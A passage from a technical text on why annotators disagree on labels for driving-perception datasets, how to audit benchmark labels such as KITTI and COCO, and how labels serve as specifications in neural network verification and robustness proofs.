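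### Four causes and a test for each

Annotators disagree for four main reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Sorting the disagreements narrows down the possible causes, but confirming one requires a test.

| Cause | Example | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator overlooks a cyclist in plain view | The same annotator labels the image again without seeing the first label | The second label differs from the first |
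| Too little information | A dark shape at dusk could be a person or a post | Annotators also see other frames or lidar data | They now agree |
| Gap or conflict in the guideline | There is no rule for a person getting out of a car | The guideline's owner adds a rule, and new annotators label the images | They agree on these images and on similar ones |
| Real difference over the concept | Annotators have to judge whether a person "intends to cross" | Each annotator records a reason | They see the same facts and cite the same rule, but draw different conclusions |

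The test for slips also shows roughly how many there are. Two equally careful people who understand a rule the same way should contradict each other about as often as each contradicts themselves. If the annotators in the example change their own labels on 5 percent of the candidates, slips explain about 10 of the 30 splits, and the other 20 have another cause. The repeat should come a few weeks later, so that people don't remember their answers. As in Amershi's test of experts, changes that go mostly in one direction suggest a shifted definition rather than slips. In VISOR, one annotator disagreed with the other four in 135 of the 187 splits, which fits slips better than a dispute over the rules. The team treated such cases as missed objects, to be fixed in a later correction round.

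*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* shows how much disagreement can remain when oversights no longer explain it. Armato and colleagues had four chest radiologists read 30 CT scans twice. In the first reading, each worked alone and marked lesions as nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules, or other lesions of at least 3 mm. In the second, each saw the others' anonymous marks and could add, delete or keep marks of their own. The procedure deliberately did not force them to agree.

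| Nodules of at least 3 mm | Working alone | After seeing the others' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by at least one radiologist | 71 | 59 |
| Marked by all four | 24 (34%) | 27 (46%) |

A radiologist who sees a colleague's mark will look at that spot, so the second reading should have removed most simple oversights. But all four radiologists agreed on only three more lesions, and the percentage rose mostly because the total shrank. In the second reading, 17 of the 59 lesions still had a mark from only one radiologist. The radiologists may have disagreed about the size, about what a nodule is, or about what the scan showed. Nobody can tell which from the counts, but a recorded reason for each mark would have helped. In the finished database, all four radiologists marked 928 of 2,669 such lesions, or 35 percent.

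Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst calculated an alpha of 0.37 for these nodules at every overlap threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, and it fell only when they required more overlap. They conclude that radiologists agree on what the nodules are and roughly where they are, and differ over their extent. But if the radiologists had agreed on which lesions were nodules, alpha would have been high at the loose thresholds. The main disagreement must be about whether a lesion counts as a nodule at all, though the lack of images that every radiologist left unmarked also lowers alpha.

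When the image contains too little information, annotators may differ even if they all follow the rule. Kognic's *How perfect can we reasonably expect annotations to be?* describes an experiment in which 14 professional annotators drew boxes around the same 2,500 or so objects in 200 traffic images. The company measured how far each box's edges were from the average of the 14 boxes. For fully visible objects, edges were rarely more than 2 pixels off. For truncated and occluded objects, the differences were much larger, reaching about 400 pixels.

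Kognic points out that telling annotators to stop at the image edge can end the disagreement over truncated objects. It considers disagreement over occluded objects harder to fix without another camera or lidar. A rule to draw only the visible part would also raise agreement, but the label would not give the planner an occluded person's position.

The experiment can't detect an error that all 14 people share, because it measures deviation from their average. Kognic, which sells annotation, also warns that its results may not carry over to other projects. Still, such measurements are a sound basis for setting tolerances. In a similar experiment with lidar, Kognic found that boxes around fully visible objects rarely had an IoU below 0.9 with the reference. A 3D acceptance threshold of 0.95, which Peng and colleagues use as an illustration, could therefore reject careful work.

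The easiest way to check for a gap in the guideline is to ask its owner to label the item from the text alone. If the owner can't, there is a gap. Pradhan and colleagues call such items ambiguous rather than difficult, because even an expert would not know what to do when the guideline doesn't settle the case. To fix a gap, the team writes a rule and has new annotators relabel the images. Half of the annotators should use the old text, since a new group might agree more for other reasons.

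In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. For sentences with several meanings, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.12. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers rewrote the sentences so that each had one meaning. They clarified the items instead of the guideline, so this is only indirect evidence that rewriting a guideline improves agreement. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites a project in which better guidelines and quality control were not enough to resolve ambiguous texts and images.

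The remaining disagreements are real differences over the concept, which may persist after annotators have read the same rule and seen the same evidence. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied which disagreements people can settle by discussion. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two text tasks: deciding whether a product review was sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Workers first answered alone, then joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". They also picked reasons for the disagreement from a list of six, including missing context, a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence and a subjective case.

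The researchers analyzed 308 groups. When everyone in a group called the case subjective, the odds of agreement were about 0.12 times what they were when nobody did. The figure was about 0.23 for a fuzzy definition and about the same for contradictory evidence. Missing context did not help predict agreement. Workers on the sentence task said they could settle disputes by checking the written definition, while workers on the sarcasm task complained that they had none.

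Workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some groups may have called a case subjective because they failed to agree. The researchers also promised a bonus to groups that unanimously chose the expert's answer, which may have encouraged people to give in. Even so, the results support recording reasons. A team can write a definition for a fuzzy class, but more discussion of a subjective case is unlikely to help.

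### One rule for everyone, or a record of the disagreement

Once the team knows the cause of a disagreement, it has to decide what label goes into the dataset. For slips, a majority vote or a correction is enough. For other causes, the team can enforce one answer or keep the disagreement.

Enforcing one answer requires adjudication, in which annotators settle a disputed label through discussion or an expert decides it. Besides picking a label, adjudicators should write a guideline for similar cases, so that one discussion can settle many later ones. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people do this after discussing a disputed item. The method first estimates why people are uncertain, then supplies more context if the item is ambiguous and organizes a discussion if people disagree. Any team should store the independent labels before discussion starts, because kappa calculated afterward would mostly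 measure how well the discussion worked.

The automotive practitioners interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues tend to favor a single answer, and one of them called consensus essential. In a position paper on data labeling, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite view, known as perspectivist, that disagreement is a source of information researchers should preserve.

The usual way to preserve it is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each class. If 34 of 51 people call a blurry animal a cat and 17 call it a dog, the soft label is 0.67 cat and 0.33 dog. During training, the model's penalty is

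−(0.67 × log q_cat + 0.33 × log q_dog),

where q_cat and q_dog are the probabilities that the model gives to each class. The penalty is lowest when q_cat is 0.67, so the model learns to be as unsure as the annotators were. With the majority label "cat", the penalty is −log q_cat, which keeps falling until the model is certain.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels and show ten classes of animals and vehicles. They collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, about 51 per image, and published them as CIFAR-10H. They trained eight network designs of the time on soft labels and on ordinary ones. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on similar images. On images of related but different things, such as zebras that count as horses,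 it rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent.

These gains are small, but soft labels had a larger effect on confidence. Networks trained on them were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This matters for a self-driving car, which can slow down when its perception system has low confidence. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because people label such tiny images differently, so the evidence concerns disagreement caused by too little information. It does not show that soft labels help when people disagree about a rule.

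Soft labels are also expensive because they require many annotators per image. If annotators in general would split evenly on an image, the share of 3 annotators who choose a given label has a standard error of 29 percentage points. The standard error is 15 points with 11 annotators, the minimum per object in a 2026 relabeling of four benchmarks, and 7 points with 51. But most images don't need so many labels. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more than 80 percent of the CIFAR-10H images had an uncertainty score below 0.1, so disagreement was concentrated in a minority. A team could collect two or three labels for every image and add more only where annotators disagree.

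For a safety function, the choice should depend on the cause of the disagreement. When annotators differ because the guideline has a gap, a single rule is better. If half of them call a person pushing a bicycle a pedestrian and the other half a rider, they can all see what the person is doing, so a soft label of 0.5 records confusion about words. Mixing box conventions can be dangerous. For the pedestrian 20 meters away whose legs are behind a parked car, a visible box gives a distance of 48 meters. Averaging the visible and full-extent boxes would give about 28 meters, a distance that neither rule gives.

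Forcing a consensus does harm when the image contains too little information. Suppose one in five annotators sees a person in a dark shape at the curb. Training on the majority label teaches the model that such shapes are background. But if the designers of an emergency brake consider a missed person 20 times as bad as a false stop, the brake should act at any probability above 1/21, or about 5 percent. A soft label of 0.2, the fraction of annotators who saw a person, is well above that threshold.

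The share of annotators who vote "person" is not the probability that a person is there. If later frames show that half of such shapes are people, the model should learn 0.5, whatever the vote share. Later frames or lidar data are therefore better than soft labels, which are for cases where a team has neither.

When annotators disagree about the concept itself, the team should look more closely at what the car needs. It can often replace a class that causes persistent disagreement, such as "intends to cross", with something annotators can see, such as "faces the road and stands within one meter of the curb". Where it can't, keeping the disagreement in the data is more honest than presenting one expert's opinion as fact. Some decisions also need a cautious default. An engineer in the study by Saeeda and colleagues warned against underestimating an object's size, because boxes that are too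 small cause problems in collision avoidance. Adjudicators choosing between two plausible boxes for that purpose should take the larger one.

Unexamined disagreement also limits what a team can learn from a test. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) used 5,000 LVIS images that two people had labeled independently to estimate the best score a detector could achieve against these contradictory labels. The ceiling was a mean average precision of between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100, and the best detectors of the time were already at the upper end of that range. Near such a ceiling, a higher score may show only that a detector has matched one annotator's habits more closely. A carmaker can avoid some of this problem by scoring its detector separately on the objects that all annotators marked and on those they disagreed about. A miss in the first group is clearly the detector's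 error, but for a miss in the second, someone first has to find out why the annotators disagreed.

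## Checking the labels against the written rules

Anyone auditing a finished dataset has to find out which rules the annotators were given before calling a label wrong. Suppose the labels for the wet intersection have no box on the child behind the parked van. In nuScenes, that would be correct if no lidar or radar point fell on her. In EuroCity Persons, it would be an error because annotators mark every visible person.

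The auditor then draws a random sample of images, has people label them again without seeing the existing labels, and checks every difference against the rules. If an old label breaks a rule, it is an error and someone should fix it. If it follows a rule, it is a labeling convention, and changing it in the sample would make the sample inconsistent with the rest of the data. If no rule covers the case, the guideline's owner has to write one before anybody can call the label right or wrong.

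Auditors who don't separate labeling conventions from labeling errors report both as errors. A recent relabeling of four public benchmarks shows that this can greatly raise the measured error rate.

### Relabeling four benchmarks

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabeled images from KITTI, Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. They paid for 5,000 hours of crowd work and aimed to label every visible object.

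For each image and class, three annotators in turn put a point on every object of that class, each seeing the earlier points and adding missing ones. They were asked to mark doubtful objects too, because an object without a point never reached the later stages. Next, an annotator drew a tight box around the object at each point, and another checked it. At least 11 annotators then saw each box with the class of its point as a suggestion. They could confirm it, pick another class or answer "can't solve", and their votes form a soft label. Doubtful objects got further votes, up to 44 in all. Finally, experts removed duplicates, such as a "car" box and a "van" box on the same vehicle. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators started from the original boxes and only added what was missing.

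Suggesting a class saves time but biases annotators toward accepting it, because they get used to clicking yes. To measure this bias, the researchers had annotators classify 1,000 objects from each dataset (for COCO, from each group of related classes) without a suggestion, which took about twice as long. In PASCAL VOC, the suggested class got 91.5 percent of the votes on average when annotators saw the suggestion and 84.5 percent when they did not. For kitchen objects in COCO, the figures were 90.2 and 73.4 percent. There was no such bias in KITTI.

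The researchers tried 371 ways of correcting the votes and kept, for each dataset or group of classes, the one that came closest to the votes without suggestions. The simplest method reduces the suggested class's share p by a weight w and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

p′ = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p).

For kitchen objects they settled on w = 0.3. If 8 of 11 annotators accept "cup", p is 0.73 and p′ is 0.44, so "cup" loses its majority. If the other three all chose "bowl", the label changes to "bowl". The correction more than halved the average bias for kitchen objects, from 16.8 to 7.2 percentage points. But it applies the same weight to an obvious cup that one person misclicked as to a doubtful one, so the individual soft labels are less reliable than the averages.

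In the results table, an object counts as labeled if one class has more than half of the corrected vote. A newly labeled object counts as "missing" if it has practically no overlap with any original box that could match it. Percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Missing, all objects | Missing, at least 40 pixels high and 80% agreement |
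|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| PASCAL VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 8.4% | 3.6% |

### One dataset, many error rates

KITTI's labels look terrible in one column and good in the other, although the images and the labels are the same. Most of the missing objects are small, and many lie in "don't care" areas, which the original annotators deliberately left unlabeled. Penquitt and colleagues also report the counts without these areas, so it is possible to follow the error rate as the rule changes:

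| Which missing objects count in KITTI | Number | Relative to original labels |
|---|---|---|
| All, with at least 50% agreement | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| Only those outside "don't care" areas | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| Also at least 25 pixels high | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Outside these areas, at least 40 pixels high, 80% agreement | 397 | 1.0% |

About 71 percent of the 22,710 missing objects lie in areas that the original rules excluded, so it would be unfair to call them errors by KITTI's annotators. But a team training a detector on KITTI still needs to know they are there.

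The right row depends on the purpose of the audit. In the negotiation card example, missing any road user within 50 meters is a safety failure. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.75 m adult at that distance is 35 pixels high and a 1.1 m child is 22 pixels high. An audit with a 40-pixel minimum would overlook both, so a 2.4 percent error rate would not show that the labels are good enough for that brake. The 2.4 percent also understates the error rate among large objects, because it divides the number of large missing objects by all the original labels, including the small ones.

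The researchers found no explicit labeling policy for KITTI and COCO, the two datasets with the biggest increases, so they studied the existing labels and wrote their own guidelines. For PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, they closely followed the official ones. Some of the increase in KITTI and COCO therefore comes from a difference in labeling conventions. For example, COCO's annotators could cover a dense group with a single "crowd" box, while the new annotators boxed each item, which raised the number of carrots from 371 to 2,039 and the number of apples from 239 to 1,186.

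Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing objects are the main source of label errors in all four datasets, which holds when every object counts. In their stricter setting, misplaced boxes outnumber missing objects in every dataset except Cityscapes, by 2,174 to 961 in KITTI. Some of KITTI's misplaced boxes may also reflect a difference in convention, because its original boxes cover a vehicle's full extent. If the new annotators boxed only the visible part, the original box for a car more than half hidden would count as misplaced, although both sets of annotators had followed their instructions.

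### What the new labels did to detector scores

The ranking of six detectors changed little when the researchers scored them on the new labels. On COCO, for example, Grounding DINO's score fell from 56.9 to 52.1 but it stayed in first place, and only detectors with adjacent ranks swapped places.

KITTI is the exception. The scores of the three detectors trained on its original labels dropped from 65–79 to about 27, while Grounding DINO, which had not been trained on them, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. But one of the three, RT-DETR, also fell from 80.2 to 44.4 on large objects, a drop that newly labeled small objects cannot explain. It seems more likely that these detectors had learned how KITTI's annotators drew boxes or sorted classes.

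Retraining supports this reading, because detectors did best on labels made the way their training labels were. Detectors trained on the new KITTI labels scored 28 to 34 points higher on the new labels than those trained on the originals, and 36 to 44 points lower on the original labels. The researchers acknowledge that only a separate set of labels or another task could show which detectors are better.

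The new labels also have errors. Experts checked 600 random images per dataset (500 for Cityscapes) and found that 11.6 percent of the visible objects were missing from the new KITTI labels, compared with 41.5 percent from the original ones. In COCO the figures were 6.1 and 13.1 percent. The experts also reviewed the 3,057 COCO boxes that existed only in the original labels and accepted two thirds of them, so the new annotators had missed about 2,000 valid boxes. The share of objects labeled with the wrong class did not fall measurably in any dataset. An auditor should treat new labels as a second opinion and check the image before overruling an original label.

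Rechecking labels too quickly can make a dataset worse. An earlier audit, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), compared several ways of checking KITTI's pedestrian labels. The fastest was to ask 11 people "Is the object a pedestrian?", which took about 38 seconds per box in total and introduced several hundred errors, more than it removed. The most thorough process took 125 seconds per box. It replaced the question with two easier ones, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing, and collected more votes on disputed boxes. The researchers counted any disagreement with the thorough process as an error, so the fastest method was bound to look worse. Still, the result makes sense, because the original question leaves each person to decide whether someone sitting on a bench counts as a pedestrian, and the two easier questions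 avoid that decision.

### Finding errors automatically

Relabeling everything is expensive, so many teams use a trained detector to choose which labels people should check. They compare the detector's predictions with the labels. Where the detector is very confident and the label disagrees, the label may be wrong.

Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, describe a well-known version. They split the dataset into five parts, train the detector on four and apply it to the fifth, and rotate until every image has predictions from a model that never saw it in training. Otherwise, the model might simply have memorized the wrong labels. ObjectLab then looks for three kinds of mistake:

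- An overlooked object, if the model predicts one with more than 95 percent confidence and no labeled box of that class is close to it.
- A badly placed box, if the labeled box overlaps poorly with the nearest predicted box of the same class.
- A swapped class, if the model predicts a different class for almost the same box with more than 95 percent confidence. In one COCO image, annotators had labeled a glass as a bowl, and the model predicted a cup with 96 percent confidence.

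ObjectLab gives each box a quality score between 0 and 1, combines the scores for each image so that the worst boxes count most, and ranks the images. Reviewers start with the lowest-scoring image.

Tkachenko and colleagues used a detector to rank COCO's 118,000 training images, then checked the 100 lowest-ranked by hand. With the stronger of the two detectors they tried, 71 of the 100 had real errors, compared with 22 when they ranked images by the detector's ordinary score on each image. They estimate that about 5 percent of COCO's images have an overlooked object. Penquitt and colleagues found 16,219 missing objects in 5,000 COCO images, more than three per image. The two teams used different images, but their results probably differ mostly because they counted different things as mistakes.

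Artificial errors are easier to find than real ones. On synthetic street scenes with deliberately damaged labels, 89 of ObjectLab's top 100 images had errors, but on a COCO subset that two other groups had relabeled, only 49 of the top 100 did. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) describes a detector trained on simulated errors and states that these probably do not cover every kind of error that occurs in practice.

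Penquitt and colleagues tested current methods on the real differences between the old and new labels. Reviewing every Grounding DINO prediction that matches no original label would uncover at least 98 percent of the errors, but a reviewer would have to check roughly 50 to 250 boxes for each error found. The simplest remedy is to review the detector's most confident predictions first. At the best cutoff, this found 62 percent of KITTI's errors, and 57 percent of the flagged boxes were real errors. For COCO, the figures were 51 and 38 percent. This approach beat ObjectLab and two other specialized methods on all four datasets, although the researchers had to adapt ObjectLab, which scores whole images, to score single boxes. The best method also depended on what counted as an error. When the researchers counted only large objects with high agreement, MetaDetect, which trains a second model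 to judge whether a detection is correct, performed best on three datasets.

Ranking can't find an object that the detector never proposes. In the 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues found that detectors failed to propose up to 44 percent of the missing pedestrians, and up to 66 percent with no minimum size. A detector trained on the dataset it is checking also learns that dataset's labeling patterns. If annotators never labeled people lying in the road, the detector learns to ignore them, and comparing its output with the labels doesn't reveal the omission. Automatic search is a good way to find many errors with little effort, but a team still needs a random sample to estimate how many remain.

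### Labels that follow no single rule

Some surprising labels reflect inconsistent labeling rather than errors or conventions. Among the COCO images that ObjectLab ranked lowest, Tkachenko and colleagues found sport utility vehicles labeled "car" in some images and "truck" in others. Annotators had labeled some sofas as chairs and some photographs of people as persons, but not others. In a few images, they had labeled the same animals both "cow" and "sheep". In one scene, the toy airplane, boat and dog had labels, but the toy people did not.

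Ren, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Strong and Reproducible Object Detector with Only Public Datasets*, found an image in which one COCO box covers a whole bunch of bananas and others cover single bananas. Their detector scored only 0.389 in average precision on books, and they found that most of the loss came from poorly placed boxes and from detections where the labels show only background. Such background detections were also the main problem for bananas. Many of them were probably real objects that the labels missed, because when Penquitt and colleagues relabeled the same images, the number of books rose from 1,161 to 3,218 and the number of bananas from 379 to 702.

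Unless COCO's annotators had a rule for sport utility vehicles, an auditor can't say whether "car" or "truck" is the wrong label for one. A majority vote over the existing labels would make them consistent but leave the definition to chance. Someone has to choose the definition, and a driving team would base it on whether its planner treats cars and trucks differently. If the planner models trucks as braking more slowly, sport utility vehicles belong with the cars.

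### When guideline, labels and need disagree

An audit can also reveal a conflict among the guideline, the labels, and what the system requires. Suppose the guideline puts wheelchair users under "rider", as in the DARS example, but annotators labeled 60 percent of them "pedestrian". The emergency brake needs "pedestrian", because its prediction model predicts higher speeds for riders.

If the team follows the guideline, it changes the 60 percent to "rider". The labels are then consistent and an audit against the guideline finds no errors, but the prediction model is wrong about every wheelchair user unless it also uses the attribute.

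If the team decides in favor of the labels, it rewrites the guideline to describe what annotators did. This takes little work and is often sensible when the labels are consistent and the system works equally well either way. It may be the only option for an inherited dataset with no guideline, and Penquitt and colleagues did much the same when they derived rules from the labels of KITTI and COCO. In the wheelchair case, it gives the right class only because most annotators guessed well, and on another question they might not have. The 40 percent of labels that disagree with the majority would still have to change.

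If the system's need takes priority, the guideline changes to "pedestrian", and the team corrects the 40 percent labeled "rider". This should be the normal outcome for a safety function, since the guideline and the labels exist to serve it. But annotators shouldn't make that decision themselves in the middle of a batch. A practitioner interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described supervisors who change annotations because they interpret them differently. Even when a supervisor has good reasons, such changes leave some batches following an unwritten rule. Until the guideline's owner issues a new version, everyone should label by the old one and flag the conflict.

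The negotiation card of Peng and colleagues already names the guideline's owner. It would help to add which of the three prevails in a conflict and who decides. The auditor also needs to see the system's requirements. According to a practitioner quoted in Saeeda and colleagues, carmakers define requirements that may never reach their suppliers directly, and a supplier in that position can only check labels against the guideline.

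### What to relabel, and what to record

Adding a new rule takes little work when software can apply it to what the annotators recorded, such as an attribute or the height of a box, but a rule that adds objects requires people to look at every image again.

Penquitt and colleagues report that one annotator needed about 3.5 seconds to search a KITTI image for one class. At that rate, having three people search all 7,481 images for a newly added class would take about 22 hours in total, plus roughly half a minute of work for each object they find. That is manageable for KITTI, but searching a million images the same way would take almost 2,900 hours before anyone had drawn a box. An interviewee in the study by Saeeda and colleagues estimated that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labeling properly would have.

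The team should relabel the test set first, since it is smaller than the training set and determines whether the system passes. The team also needs to label both sets under the same version of the rules, or at least know when the versions differ. The KITTI detectors lost 36 to 44 points on labels made under other rules, and anyone who saw only the score would think the detectors had failed.

Corrections and rule changes need separate records. If an annotator overlooked a cyclist, the team corrects the label and the guideline version stays the same. If the guideline's owner moves wheelchair users to "pedestrian", the guideline gets a new version, and the old labels were not errors when the annotators made them. For each changed label, the team should keep the old value, the rule that applied, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. Otherwise, the next auditor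 may compare last year's labels with this year's rules and report errors in labels that were correct when they were made.

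## Using labels as the specification in formal verification

Even with perfect labels, a team can only test a network on the images it has, whereas formal verification can cover infinitely many images at once. A program called a verifier takes a trained network and a property, then tries to prove that the network has the property for every input in some region. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) states the task in much the same form as Hoare's preconditions and postconditions: for every input x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)), where f is the network. The verifier takes P and Q as given, so the proof is only as useful as the property somebody wrote. Because of the grounding problem, nobody can write P as "x shows a pedestrian", so researchers usually start from a labeled image and describe the inputs close to it.

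### One label and a radius

According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the property that researchers study most is adversarial robustness, which means that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image don't change the network's answer. The usual version is local robustness. For an image x with the label y and a radius ε, it requires that

for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, the network answers y.

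An invented image has only two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An annotator has labeled it "pedestrian", and the network outputs "pedestrian" whenever max(0, 2a − b) is above 0.2. For this image the value is 0.6, so the output matches the label. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible value is 0.3, at a = 0.4 and b = 0.5. Because 0.3 is still above 0.2, this one calculation proves that the network outputs "pedestrian" for every image in that range. If each pixel may change by up to 0.2, the value can fall to 0, at a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, and the verifier returns that image as a counterexample.

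Real networks contain hundreds or thousands of such max(0, …) steps, called ReLUs, and an exact proof may have to consider many combinations of them. Many verifiers therefore calculate bounds on the output, which is faster but sometimes inconclusive.

Only the label y in this property comes from a person. The rest is an assumption that every image within ε deserves the same label. Some definitions leave out even the label. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines a network as locally robust if it gives every changed image the same answer as the original. As with other invariants, a network can meet this definition with consistently wrong answers. The label has an effect only if somebody first checks the network's answer for the original image against it.

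### When the label is wrong or the right answer changes

A verifier can't detect a wrong label. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) shows a test image from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, that is labeled 7 but looks much like a 1. If a team uses that label as the specification, a network that answers "7" for the image and every image near it passes verification, and a network that answers "1" fails.

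The label may also record a convention. Under the DARS example rules, a wheelchair user is a rider, so a verifier could prove that the network outputs "rider" for every image near a given photograph of a wheelchair user. The proof would be correct, but it would not show that "rider" is the right class for the brake's prediction model.

The assumption about nearby images can fail even when the label is right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter which digit people see in an image. For each of 100 MNIST test images, their software found the closest training image of a different digit and changed the original toward it within a fixed radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labeled the results. At a radius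 of 0.4, at least 70 percent of the labelers agreed on a new digit for 37 percent of the automated images and 88 percent of the hand-edited ones.

The researchers tested these images on a network with a proof that, for at least 87 percent of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it depart from the original label. On the automatically generated images, the network matched the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people's labels for the altered images only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but the range of changes it covers includes images that deserve a different label, and the network has provably learned to ignore the difference.

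A radius of 0.4 is large, since it can turn a black pixel medium gray. But the problem also occurs at 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness range, the standard radius for CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked the most robust network of its time and succeeded on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified the altered images and judged that 727 no longer fit their original labels. For 39 percent of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

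The count is rough because it relies on only three people, all from the research team. It also differs from a count of noticeable changes, since someone can notice noise on a photograph of a horse and still see a horse. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognized more than 80 percent of images altered at this radius as altered. Despite the rough count, removing the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 percent, so a fair part of its apparent weakness came from the property used to test it.

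To solve this, a measure of distance would have to put images with the same label close together and images with different labels far apart. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had one could always classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest labeled example. A perfect region around a labeled pedestrian would therefore require the missing definition of "pedestrian".

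### How far an obstruction may grow

For some changes, the annotation guideline already determines when the label stops applying. Suppose annotators label a pedestrian when at least 20 percent of the body is visible. A verifier starts with an image of a pedestrian in full view, 80 pixels high, and a gray rectangle rises from the feet as the hood of a parked car might. If s is the hidden share of the body, the property can be:

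for every s from 0 to 0.8, the network detects a pedestrian.

Annotators who follow the guideline would label every image in this range, so a written rule supports the assumption that the label still applies.

The property can't extend to s = 0.85 because annotators left people that hidden unlabeled, so a network that misses a person at 85 percent has done what it was trained to do. Requiring the network to report nothing beyond 80 percent would be absurd for an emergency brake, so the best choice is to leave the output unspecified there. If the brake has to react to the child behind the van, who is perhaps 90 percent hidden, the team has to change the guideline, relabel the data and retrain the network before extending the property.

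The guideline also has to specify whether the 20 percent refers to height or area. If it refers to height, the rectangle may cover 64 of the 80 rows and leave the top 16, roughly the head and the tops of the shoulders. If it refers to area, the rectangle may cover fewer rows, because by the body shares that Gilroy and colleagues use, the head and more than half of the upper torso have to be visible. A team that writes the property in rows when its annotators judged area would fail the network on images that the annotators skipped.

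The required output also depends on the guideline. If the guideline calls for boxes around only the visible part of an object, the correct box shrinks as the rectangle rises, so a perfect detector would eventually violate a property that compares every detection with the original box.

Annotators tend to disagree most near the limit, so a careful team might restrict the property to shares on which the annotators agreed in the pilot, for example those up to 70 percent.

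Guo and colleagues show that a verifier can handle obstructions in principle. They add layers in front of a network that generate every position of a rectangle of a given size, then verify the combined network. The user chooses the size, and nothing in the method indicates how large a rectangle is reasonable. In one example, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels makes a network read a 70 km/h sign as 30 km/h. They tested the method on six fully connected networks, which are simpler than the networks that perception systems use. Their rectangles are either a single color or made of pixels that each change by a limited amount, so a proof would not cover a real car hood with reflections.

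Guidelines rarely have a rule for frost on the lens or a blurred image, but a team can measure how much of either people can tolerate before their accuracy drops. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed about 2,000 participants original and altered images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. The researchers scored each alteration by its visible loss of quality, with 0 meaning none, and found the score at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost, this was 0.84. They require a network to be as accurate on images altered up to that point as on the originals.

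These limits are averages over many images, so a particular image may become unreadable before reaching the limit. They also depend on the data. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the limit for frost was 0.61. The researchers checked the requirement on samples of images, so their result is statistical evidence, not a proof. But they replaced a radius that somebody had picked with one that people's answers support, and a team could do the same for pedestrians seen through rain.

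### Regions too small to reach a new image

Geng and colleagues object to local robustness for a different reason. They call the usual practice "data as specification" because it defines correct behavior only in the neighborhoods of labeled images. They consider such a specification overfitted because it covers almost nothing beyond the reference images.

In an example from Geng and colleagues, a network mistakes a slightly altered 1 for an 8, although no pixel differs from a training image by more than 0.2. Any region around that training image where the network can be proved correct must therefore have a radius below 0.2. A test image of a 1, whose closest training image is that same image, lies much farther away. Across all of MNIST, the smallest distance between two images of the same digit was well above 0.05, the largest radius used for MNIST in the 2021 competition for verifiers. Geng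 and colleagues report that neighborhoods of the training images covered none of the test images.

Increasing the radius doesn't help. If two people write a 1 a few pixels apart, some pixels are white in one image and black in the other, so the distance between the images is close to 1. A region of that radius would contain nearly every possible image, including all the other digits. Even at a radius of 0.3 or 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues found images that people read as a different digit. A car never receives exactly the same picture twice, so a team could prove local robustness for every pedestrian in its training set without proving anything about the pedestrians the car later encounters.

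The specification is missing the data manifold, the distribution of inputs that the network will actually receive. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes it as crucial to most attempts to specify correctness, but nobody has a formula for the manifold of street images. Current work still uses neighborhoods around individual images. For example, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes local robustness in terms of small perturbations of a given image.

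### Patterns taken from the network itself

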